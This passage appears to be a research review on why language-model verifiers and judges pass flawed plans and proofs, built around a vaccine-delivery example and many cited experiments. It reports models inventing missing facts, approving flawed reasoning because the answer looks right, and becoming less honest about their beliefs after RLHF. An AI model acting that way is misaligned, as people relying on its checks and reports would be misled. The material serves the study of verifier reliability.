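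Asking a verifier about the goal doesn't always work, however. It helped Qwen3.8-27B much less, and the vaccine verifier invented a depot even though it was asked whether the plan met the clinic's needs. Fixed rules also settled every outcome in Arunkumar's cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking about the goal stops a model from making up facts when the rules are incomplete.

### When every step works but the goal fails

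Some flaws show up only in the final result. If a customer walks to the car wash, for example, nothing goes wrong until they arrive without the car. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls these flaws *latent failures* and studies them in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects.

In one example, a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but the salad is unsafe to eat, and nothing the robot does later can clean it. In another, the robot leaves out the baking powder, so the cake doesn't rise even though the mixing and baking go smoothly.

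Six models wrote plans for a robot to prepare 100 recipes. A program ran each plan step by step, checking each step's preconditions, and then inspected the final state of the kitchen. It marked a surface as contaminated if raw meat touched it, and did the same for any food that later touched that surface. If the robot served contaminated food without cooking it, the program recorded a failure.

Lu and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce failures. In the first, the model drafted a whole plan and then reviewed it with a checklist that covered missing steps, food safety and appliances. In the second, the model predicted the consequences of each action before adding it to the plan, and changed the action if it predicted a problem. The table gives the share of plans with at least one latent failure.

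| Model | Plain prompt | Review of the draft | Simulation before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 14% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46% | 39% | 37% |

With the plain prompt, between 29% and 56% of the plans had latent failures. Some of these count as failures only because of goals that the recipe doesn't state. For instance, the program penalises a robot that leaves the oven on, even if the cake is perfect. It is reasonable to expect the robot to turn the oven off, but a verifier given only a recipe and the goal "bake a cake" could fairly pass the plan with a warning.

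Simulation reduced the number of latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lu and colleagues conclude that simulation works better than review, but their figures support this less clearly for latent failures, since slightly fewer of both models' plans had at least one after review than after simulation. Simulation's clear advantage for these models was in reducing violated preconditions, such as reaching for an egg while already holding a bowl. GPT-5.4 violated at least one precondition in 74% of its plans with the plain prompt, 63% after review and 38% with simulation.

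This is encouraging for verifiers, because a verifier also reads a finished plan. But the models in SIMMER rewrote their own plans and never had to pass or fail one, so the study doesn't show how many flawed plans they would have approved. Review helped the four other models much less, and three of them made more total mistakes per plan afterward.

Lu and colleagues then split the simulation prompt into two parts, one telling the model to track the state of the kitchen and the other to check for hazards, and tested each with GPT-5.4. Tracking alone more than halved violated preconditions but left latent failures at 1.13 per plan, about the same as the 1.11 without it. Checking for hazards alone cut latent failures to 0.55, and the two together cut them to 0.34. Tracking seems to help with latent failures only if the model also has a criterion for what counts as a bad result. A verifier could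 track the vaccine through all 30 hours of the drive and still pass the plan if it didn't compare the temperature on arrival with the 8 °C limit.

Feedback during the task didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-5.4 received an update from the simulated kitchen after each action, violated preconditions fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. A report that an action succeeded doesn't reveal a latent failure, and changing the plan along the way created new chances to cause one. Similarly, a driver following the 24-hour vaccine plan would see nothing go wrong on the road unless somebody checked the temperature in the boxes.

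## Why do models supply the missing facts?

The vaccine verifier calculated that the boxes would run out six hours early, then assumed there was a depot that the plan didn't mention. Researchers have suggested several reasons why a model might supply missing facts like this, and more than one could be true. They tested these explanations mostly on mathematics problems, so what each one implies for the vaccine plan is only a prediction.

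### A usable fact may stop the model from checking

Madiraju proposes that models check a premise mainly when they can't complete a calculation. If a problem lacks a number it needs, the model reports the gap. If somebody supplies the number, the model can calculate an answer and is less likely to check where the number came from.

He tested this on school arithmetic problems, using questions that couldn't be answered from the information given, such as what goods cost in total when they had no prices. Each question began with an unsupported premise that was either *usable* ("Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3") or *inert* ("Given that Wendi was born in Ohio"). The premise was about either a person in the problem or someone not mentioned in it. He gave every model all 150 items for each of the four combinations.

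| Model | Person in the problem? | Flagged: inert | Flagged: usable | Answered: inert | Answered: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Yes | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No | 86.7% | 64.0% | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 69.3% | 55.3% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 90.7% | 79.3% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
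| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 92.0% | 84.0% | 23.3% | 38.7% |

A reply counted as "flagged" if it included a statement that the question could not be answered from the information given, and as "answered" if it included an answer anyway. Some replies did both. With a usable premise, flagging fell by 8 to 30 percentage points and answering rose by 9 to 37. All 16 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Flagging still fell in the larger model of each family, but by less than in the smaller one.

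In one example, a model had to give Jones's total in dollars after an irrelevant remark that he was born in Ohio. It replied that there was "no financial information provided in the problem". When the question included an invented price of $3, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. So the model could tell that the problem gave no price, but it didn't mention this when the question supplied one.

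Madiraju himself objects that someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" is asking for an answer on that basis, and that accepting the premise is the ordinary accommodation Lewis described. Nobody told the models to reject such premises, so $42 is a legitimate answer to a conditional question. Some replies about reading passages are harder to defend, because they introduced the invented premise with the words "The passage states".

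In another experiment, Madiraju either deleted an intermediate number from a chain of reasoning or replaced it with a wrong one. When the number came late in the chain, Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion, but only 34.5% of the time after a replacement. Nobody had asked the model to suppose anything, and it could have checked the wrong number against the problem. But he ran this experiment on only one small model.

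If plans work the same way, a verifier that isn't told the holding time should often report that it's missing, but should pass the plan more readily if the planner writes "assuming the boxes last 36 hours". The depot fits this explanation less well, because the verifier came up with it unprompted. A model may treat a fact from its own reasoning like one it was given, but the experiment didn't test that. Madiraju's results for judges also count against this explanation, since his largest model objected to invented facts more often than to missing steps.

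### A right answer can excuse bad steps

A verifier may also decide that the result is right and then judge the steps leniently. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, call this *answer confirmation bias*. They studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. Such a model often grades a solution by solving the problem itself. If its answer matches the solution's, it may overlook a bad step or invent a justification for it.

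To test this, Sun and colleagues built 1,001 solutions with correct final answers and flawed reasoning. Some relied on a premise the researchers had deleted from the problem, which makes them the closest to the vaccine example. Others skipped a step, put the steps in random order, or argued in a circle. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass. The researchers instructed them to give 0 to any solution that made up premises, and included an example.

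The nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and to at most 2.6% of solutions whose reasoning and answer were both wrong. But of the solutions with flawed reasoning and a right answer, Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and OpenAI's o1 to 74.8%. A group of 195 American adults, tested on easier items, solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions, a much smaller gap between solving and judging. However, they did little better than chance when a step was missing.

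One problem describes a 60-mile bicycle trip with a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that the stops were 25 miles apart. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the solution never used the 15 miles, but inferred that the student must have "internally used" them and gave full marks. The model invented the missing step, but this is a mild case because the problem does supply the 15 miles.

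Excuses like this largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong. But a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also looked inside four open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, at each of its layers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. If h is the list of activations, the probe estimates the probability that the reasoning is valid as

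P(valid) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a probe succeeds on solutions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about validity, whether or not the model uses it.

Sun and colleagues trained a probe on sound solutions the model had passed and flawed solutions it had rejected. For gpt-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new solutions of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions the model had passed. As the model reasoned about these wrongly passed solutions, further probes' estimate of the probability that they were valid began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

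These probes could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of validity, because the sound solutions in their training examples were exactly the ones the model had passed. Such a probe would always be wrong about flawed solutions that the model passes. Sun and colleagues therefore trained another probe with examples of those solutions included. For gpt-oss-20B, its accuracy on them was still close to chance.

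The results differed by type of flaw. For solutions with shuffled steps, probes on three models were right 84% to 92.5% of the time, whereas the models' own verdicts were right 17% to 50%. The activations therefore contained signs of the flaw that the verdicts didn't reflect. For missing premises, the probes were right 66% to 78% of the time and the verdicts 63% to 73%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models really fail to detect missing premises. If so, a verifier that passes a plan with no holding time may have failed to detect the gap.

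The final experiment, *causal patching*, tested whether the answer affects the verdict. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had passed and raised each final answer by one, which made it wrong. They recorded the model's activations at the altered answer, then ran the model on the original solution and replaced its activations at the answer with the recorded ones. The text still showed the right answer, but the model processed it as if it were wrong. This changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts from pass to fail, depending on the model.

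So the answer influences the verdict. But a wrong answer is also a good reason to fail a solution, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the model then detected the original flaw. In one example, gpt-oss-20B had passed a circular argument about simplifying an expression. After patching, it failed the argument because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but still didn't flag the circularity. Removing the answer would better test whether a right answer makes models miss bad steps.

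Sun and colleagues found similar failures in *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. They suggest that the usual training method may be partly responsible. To label a step, developers often have another model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in a faulty step and still reach the right answer, so the step gets a good label. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but such labels would teach a process reward model to pass any step that a capable solver could fix.

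A plan has no answer key, and the closest equivalent is the verifier's own assessment of whether the vaccine can arrive cold. If the verifier generates the idea of changing the ice packs, it may pass the plan even though the plan doesn't mention it. One way to test this would be to move the deadline to noon on Thursday, so that the van arrives a day late whatever happens to the ice. If the verifier accepted the warm boxes because success seemed plausible, it should now flag them as well as the delay.

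### Near-misses look like sound work

The 24-hour and 36-hour plans differ in only one number, so a verifier that relies on its overall impression would tend to pass both. It would probably still reject a plan to deliver by bicycle.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same problems, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. They accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones, and they miss small errors in nearly correct work. Giving them a rubric of explicit criteria made their verdicts more accurate, which suggests asking the vaccine verifier specifically whether the boxes last as long as the drive.

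Other studies have found the same bias towards acceptance. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on competition mathematics in which a verifier passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong.

Some of this leniency has nothing to do with resemblance to sound work, because judges sometimes accept responses that contain no argument to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges received only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

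A model could also look lenient simply because it prefers to answer "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". It also cites a study of legal texts in which models leaned towards "no" in English. A preference for "yes" would lead a model to approve plans of every kind, so it would not explain why models are especially likely to pass near-misses.

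Models' tendency to accept plans can even reverse when they write a program to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested such programs from 19 models on the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted). As with the Z3 solver in the contract study, this is probably because a program applies only the conditions written into it.

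Even when the near-miss explanation holds, it accounts for overlooked flaws better than for invented facts. The vaccine verifier, for example, had already found the one number that mattered.

### A verifier may share the planner's blind spots

If the model that wrote the vaccine plan tends to overlook holding times, a copy of it, or a related model trained on similar data, may also overlook them when checking the plan. If this explanation is right, a verifier from a different model family should catch the problem more often. This is one reason to have Claude review GPT's plans and GPT review Claude's, as GitHub does.

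*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including arithmetic, Sudoku and science questions. Each model checked answers from itself, from its own family and from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

The study also measured the benefit of a verifier as its *gain*:

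gain = (share of passed answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct)

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of the answers that pass a check are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked the work of models from other families.

To measure how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were, the researchers used a language-processing program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The more alike the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families. This is only a correlation, because nobody made two models more alike and measured the effect.

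Strong models may also make errors that are hard for anyone to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier showed the same pattern, whatever its model family. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors didn't come from a harder set of problems.

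Zhou and colleagues found in individual cases that weak models often contradicted themselves, which revealed their errors. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A plan that includes a depot from the start might be equally hard to fault, since every later step would be consistent with it.

Strong models' errors may be harder to spot. This complicates the finding about self-checking, because a strong model that checks its own work is also checking a strong model's work. If this were the only cause, verifiers from the same family and from other families should miss the errors about equally often, but *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verifiers did better when checking models from other families. Both the difficulty of the errors and the shared family probably matter, though the studies don't show how much each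 one does.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were checking. That would explain how blind spots let wrong answers through, because a model that makes the same mistake twice gets two matching answers. It would also link this explanation to answer confirmation bias, except that here the confirmed answer is wrong.

A blind spot shared by the planner and the verifier could make the verifier miss the short holding time. It would explain the assumed depot only if both tended to assume that help is available on the road. The studies counted verdicts and didn't record which facts the verifiers had assumed.

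### Training may teach models to cooperate

Developers train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer responses that accept their premises and help them proceed, a chatbot might learn to read everything as cooperatively as possible. When asked to check the vaccine plan, it would then try to make the plan work.

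Training on human preferences may lead models to supply missing facts, but this is still a hypothesis. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if people's comparisons favour responses that match the user's premises, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training against it then makes agreement with false premises more common. The argument concerns agreement with users, and the paper doesn't test verifiers.

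*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how RLHF affected a model's honesty. The model had information that something was true, information that it was false, or no information about it. The association between this information and the model's claims, measured with Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards. The model's beliefs, measured separately with multiple-choice questions, hadn't deteriorated to the same extent, so it seems to have become less inclined to report them. A verifier that behaved this way might mention a depot even though it could tell that it had no evidence of one, but the experiment didn't involve checking anyone's work.

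Reinforcement finetuning, a different kind of training, has clearer effects. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) rewarded four small models for correct answers to mathematics problems. All the problems had answers, so "I don't know" never earned a reward, even though the prompt allowed it. After training, the models almost never said "I don't know", even on problems the researchers had made unanswerable.

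In one of these problems, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original, the integers start at 1, but the altered version leaves this out. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was right, but nothing in the problem gave the number 18. A verifier that did the same with the vaccine plan would make up a holding time for the boxes and then correctly calculate that it is longer than the drive.

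Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for responding "I don't know" to those. On their own test of unanswerable problems, the refusal rate rose from 2% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It barely changed for the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on answerable problems fell somewhat, for example from 90% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school arithmetic.

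This shows that training can make models fill gaps, and that different training can largely undo it. But the models were answering questions, and they were rewarded for correct answers rather than for pleasing anyone. Some models also favour "no", and GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring, which counts against a general habit of agreeing. Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly, which would require comparing how the same model verifies both sound and broken plans before and after preference training.

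### Which explanations have causal evidence?

Experiments support a causal claim in three cases. Madiraju changed whether a premise was usable, Sun and colleagues changed how a model processed the answer, and Shi and colleagues changed what training rewarded. All three changes affected what the models did, but only Sun and colleagues' models were judging solutions. The evidence on similar models is correlational. Saying that models lean towards accepting near-misses describes their behaviour but doesn't explain it, and the effect of helpfulness training on verifiers is untested.

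None of these experiments used plans written in ordinary language. In the closest result, GPT-4 approved most of its own invalid Blocksworld plans. It may miss the same errors when checking plans as when writing them, but no other model checked these plans, so a different verifier might have approved just as many.

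## Which instructions reduce the failure, and which backfire?

The easiest way to deal with a lenient verifier is to change its prompt, which needs no training, tools or second model. The obvious change is to tell the vaccine verifier to use only the facts it was given, so that it doesn't assume there is a depot.

### Confining the model to the material

A small pilot study suggests that such an instruction can work very well when a model answers questions. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions. In 25 of the 30 cases, the text covered only one or two of the parts.

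Many of the texts encouraged a wrong guess. In one, migrants to Britain pay a health surcharge and their families are entitled to the same state healthcare as they are, but the text omits what care the migrants get for paying it. A reader could easily conclude that the whole family gets free care.

With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the question parts that the reference material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added a short instruction that began "Answer only from the reference material above." It told the model that if the material didn't cover part of the question, it should "say so for that part instead of answering it from your own knowledge". The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

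The instruction rarely stopped the models from answering parts that the text covered. Haiku answered all of these parts with or without the instruction, while the share Llama left unanswered rose from 1% to 7%.

Haiku also graded the answers, including its own. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, the improvement was about as large, from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. But Sonnet found far more cases in which a model answered a covered part and added something unsupported. Even with the instruction, Sonnet found this on 17% of covered parts for Haiku and 19% for Llama, compared with 2% and 8% when Haiku graded.

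Most of these remaining errors overstated the material. For example, "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No". A verifier could make the same mistake with a holding time by treating "the boxes usually last 36 hours" as a guarantee.

The main limitation is that these models answered questions and did not verify anything. A model that has to supply a fact can detect that the text lacks it, but a verifier may never detect that its verdict depends on a missing fact. In the contract study by Wang and colleagues, models made this kind of error despite a similar instruction. Neither that study nor the pilot measured the instruction's effect on a verifier, and Madiraju lists testing such an instruction among the most important next steps for his work.

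The instruction may also work better for some kinds of gap than for others. Mohammadi cites a 2026 study by Setiawan, which found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. If that holds for plans, the instruction should help more when nobody gives a holding time than when the planner writes "assuming the boxes last 36 hours".

Taken literally, the instruction would also rule out safe assumptions, such as fuel in the van.

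### Choosing a label first

Madiraju tried a different instruction on Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model in his study, telling it to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392. The instruction also failed at its main purpose, since the rate at which the model correctly rejected questions with contradictory information fell from 0.300 to 0.050.

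Madiraju tested one prompt on one small model and concludes only that this remedy failed. It may have failed because the model had to choose a label before working through the problem, though he didn't test this. A verifier that must begin its reply with "pass" or "fail" hasn't yet compared the 24 hours with the 30. Mohammadi's instruction let models decide about each part as they reached it, but he also used larger models, so the order of the steps may not explain the difference.

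### Checking every step in turn

In the self-critique study by Bohnet and colleagues, models checked and revised their own formal plans. For each action, the prompt required the model to find the preconditions in the rules of the problem, check whether they held, and write out the resulting situation. Only after doing this for every action was the model to conclude that the plan was correct, was wrong, or didn't reach the goal.

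The last of those verdicts is the right one for the 24-hour vaccine plan. Every precondition holds, so the verifier can find the flaw only by writing out the situation on arrival and comparing it with the goal.

Bohnet and colleagues removed the parts of the prompt one after another to find out which ones mattered. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks.

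| Checking prompt | Final plans correct | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules of the problem | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3,400 |

About 56% of the first plans were correct, so the barest prompt led to almost no improvement, even though it still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step. The model stops revising as soon as it approves a plan, so the lower number of calls suggests that it approved plans sooner, including many wrong ones. Though indirect, this is the best available evidence that wording alone can make a model less likely to pass a flawed plan.

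The gain varied widely between kinds of problem. Besides Blocksworld and basic Logistics, covered earlier, Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the following sets.

| Problem set | First plan correct | After own checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Grid (a robot, keys and rooms) | 57.7% | 75.2% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% |
| Movie | 3.8% | 100% |
| Satellite | 4.7% | 91.4% |
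| Grippers | 25.7% | 79.0% |
| Grid | 9.5% | 53.3% |
| Goldminer | 2.8% | 32.3% |
| Depot | 0% | 20.9% |
| Ferry | 44.8% | 61.9% |
| Rovers | 0% | 7.6% |
| Visitall | 96.1% | 99.0% |

The last nine sets contain only 21 problems each. The gains also depend on the model both noticing a bad plan and then writing a better one. On the hard Mini-Grid problems, even a perfect checker would have raised the success rate only to 52.3%, so poor planning accounted for much of the failure there.

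Checking helped less when problems were written in ordinary language. In a side experiment with prompts from an earlier study, it raised success on Blocksworld from 39.2% to 65.0% in formal notation, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% in English. Everyday plans also come without a list of preconditions, so the verifier has to write its own. In the CORE benchmark, prompts that asked for such a list brought little or no gain once both versions of each scenario counted.

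### When one reported error is enough

A verifier that catches a flaw only some of the time will catch it more often if it checks repeatedly. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run several checks of the same proof and reject it if any check reports an error. Rohlfs and colleagues used the opposite rule to reduce false rejections, failing an output only if every run failed it.

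Suppose one check passes a flawed plan with probability f and fails a sound plan with probability r. If n checks are independent, then

false acceptance rate = fⁿ

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Verifier A from the earlier scoring example passes 40% of broken plans and fails 5% of sound ones. Repeating its check would have these effects:

| Number of checks | False acceptance | False rejection |
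|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 40.1% |

The first few checks bring most of the benefit. Going from five checks to ten would stop one more broken plan in a hundred, but would also reject about 17 or 18 additional sound ones.

If a verifier notices a subtle flaw in only one run out of four, a majority vote will usually miss it, and adding more runs makes a miss more likely. Under the pessimistic rule, 12 independent runs would catch the same flaw about 97% of the time. In a preliminary experiment by Huang and colleagues, majority voting barely changed the results, while the pessimistic rule kept improving them as the researchers added checks.

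Real checks aren't independent, because the same model reads the same text each time. Verifier A's rate of 40% could mean that every broken plan has a 40% chance of passing each check, but it could also mean that 40% of broken plans pass every time. In the second case, repeating the check doesn't help. If the vaccine verifier assumes there is a depot on every run, ten runs will all approve the plan.

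The results for GPT-5-mini show how far the formula can be from reality. A single check passed 92.3% of sound proofs. If 12 checks were independent, only about 38% of sound proofs would survive them all. Huang and colleagues report a *balanced F1 score* of 0.87 for 12 checks. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs passed and the share of flawed proofs caught:

balanced F1 = 2pq / (p + q),

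where p and q are those two shares. Even if the 12 checks caught every flawed proof, a score of 0.87 would require them to have passed about 77% of the sound ones. So the checks must mostly have objected to the same sound proofs, which makes repetition less costly than the formula predicts. Errors that recur on the same flawed proofs make it less useful too.

A more efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 300 solutions to olympiad problems, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% (calculated from its F1 score) to 84%. False rejections rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. The method cost 1.4 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for a single check and 7.1 cents for 12 checks of the whole proof.

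Huang and colleagues read 20 of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejections and found that 10 identified a critical error the human graders had missed, six concerned minor errors and four were nonsense. With the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The pessimistic rule suits a verifier whose objections are usually sound, because a single bad objection is enough to reject good work.

A verifier can also be so strict that repetition could only do harm. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) describes a test in which models received the complete rules of a database and had to classify 100 of its states as legal or illegal. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort labelled all 50 illegal states correctly but didn't accept any of the 50 legal ones. A program that applied the same rules made no mistakes.

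The mathematics prompt already told the verifier to check that the solution "does not introduce any additional assumptions", but GPT-5-mini still passed about a third of the flawed proofs in a single check. Nobody tested the prompt without that line, so its effect is unknown. The prompt also told the verifier to pass work with only minor, easily fixed problems. That is reasonable for a misprint in a proof, but a verifier checking a plan might also consider adding fresh ice packs an easy fix and pass a flawed plan.

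### Several requirements in one prompt

Plans usually have more than one goal, and a verifier may judge a requirement differently when it appears in a list than when it appears alone. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations. It used 57 short rules based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each model judged every rule alone and then the whole list at once.

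In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old and wants a simple answer. The chatbot gives a dose and adds that it would probably try the drug for a few weeks. One of the 57 rules forbids advice that normally requires a licence, such as medical advice. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged that rule alone, but found none when it judged all 57.

Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the list, and almost all of those rates were lower. To measure the overall effect, Liao and colleagues scored a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. They counted a judge as consistent if its verdict on the whole list equaled the highest score it gave to any single rule. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations when given two rules and in 40–80% when given all 57.

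Some of that growth may come from false alarms in the separate checks because, as in pessimistic verification, a single reported violation is enough to flag a response. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would flag about 44% of responses that had no violations. Liao and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so they could show that the verdicts conflict but not which are right.

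In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared judges' answers with reference answers. Judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist, and explicit reasoning also helped. This supports separate checks, but the test's design probably favours that result. The researchers discarded every criterion on which four models agreed when reading the full checklist, and took most of the reference answers from models that had looked at one criterion at a time. In a sample of 160 items, people agreed with the reference answers 85% of the time.

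Asking judges to be more methodical isn't a reliable substitute for checking each rule separately. When Liao and colleagues made judges write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict, Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna became more consistent, but Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 became less consistent. The overall verdicts almost always matched the rule verdicts in the same reply, so the judges could combine their verdicts correctly. But they judged individual rules differently when they saw the whole list.

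Rewriting the rules to make them less ambiguous helped more. Liao and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B revise the list, and the two best revisions added explicit priorities and exceptions. In tests on 500 new conversations, Gemma's verdicts went from inconsistent to consistent in 17.8% of them with one revision and 21.4% with the other, and from consistent to inconsistent in only 4.0%.

This suggests that a verifier should check each of a plan's goals in a separate conversation and reject the plan if any goal fails, but neither study tested this. The vaccine plan has only three goals, so the benefit may be much smaller than with 57 rules. Checking goals separately fits the finding that explicit criteria make verifiers more accurate, but each extra check adds a chance of a false rejection.

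A model that checks each goal separately can also pass a plan by making assumptions that contradict each other. Suppose the clinic needs the vaccine by half past ten. The model might pass the temperature goal by assuming that the driver stops for an hour to change the ice packs, then pass the deadline by assuming that the driver never stops. Either goal can be met alone, but not both on the same journey, so the model must judge the same plan, exactly as written, in every check.

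### A sample prompt

The following prompt combines the more promising instructions. It is for one goal at a time.

> Decide whether this plan, carried out exactly as written, meets the goal below. For each step in order, write what it requires, whether the given facts or earlier steps provide it, and what the situation is afterwards. Then compare the final situation with the goal. You may use general knowledge and assume that things work normally unless the facts suggest otherwise. Do not add steps, places, supplies or figures. If the result depends on a missing fact, name that fact instead of supplying it. Finish with one verdict: "meets the goal", "does not meet the goal" or "undetermined".

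The developer runs this prompt a few times for each goal. If the model reports a broken step in any run, the developer marks the plan as failed, ideally after someone confirms that the step is broken. If no run reports a broken step but at least one identifies a missing fact that would decide the result, the developer marks the plan as undetermined.

| Part | Closest test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
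| Asking whether the plan meets the goal | Arunkumar's three judges, on advice to people whose requests had been denied | Fixed rules decided every case |
| Going through every step before the verdict | Bohnet and colleagues, on formal plans | The rules listed every precondition |
| Naming a missing fact instead of supplying it | Mohammadi, on questions about reference texts | The models were answering, not verifying |
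| Checking one goal at a time | Liao and colleagues, on rules for chatbots; Pan and colleagues, on instructions | Neither used plans |
| Failing the plan after one reported error | Huang and colleagues, on mathematical proofs | Weak models often raise false objections |
| Allowing ordinary working conditions | None | Its effect on either kind of error is unknown |

Nobody has tested the whole prompt, and parts that help separately may not help together. The STAR prompt, for example, lost most of its effect inside a longer prompt. The first thing to test is the sentence about ordinary working order. It should stop a strict verifier from rejecting sound plans because they don't mention fuel, but a lenient verifier might count a depot on a long road as ordinary and assume there is one.

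## What does requiring evidence achieve, and what does it cost?

Under an *evidence requirement*, a verdict counts only if the verifier ties it to a quoted passage, an observation or a formal check. Someone else can then check the verdict, whereas an instruction not to invent facts works only if the verifier obeys it.

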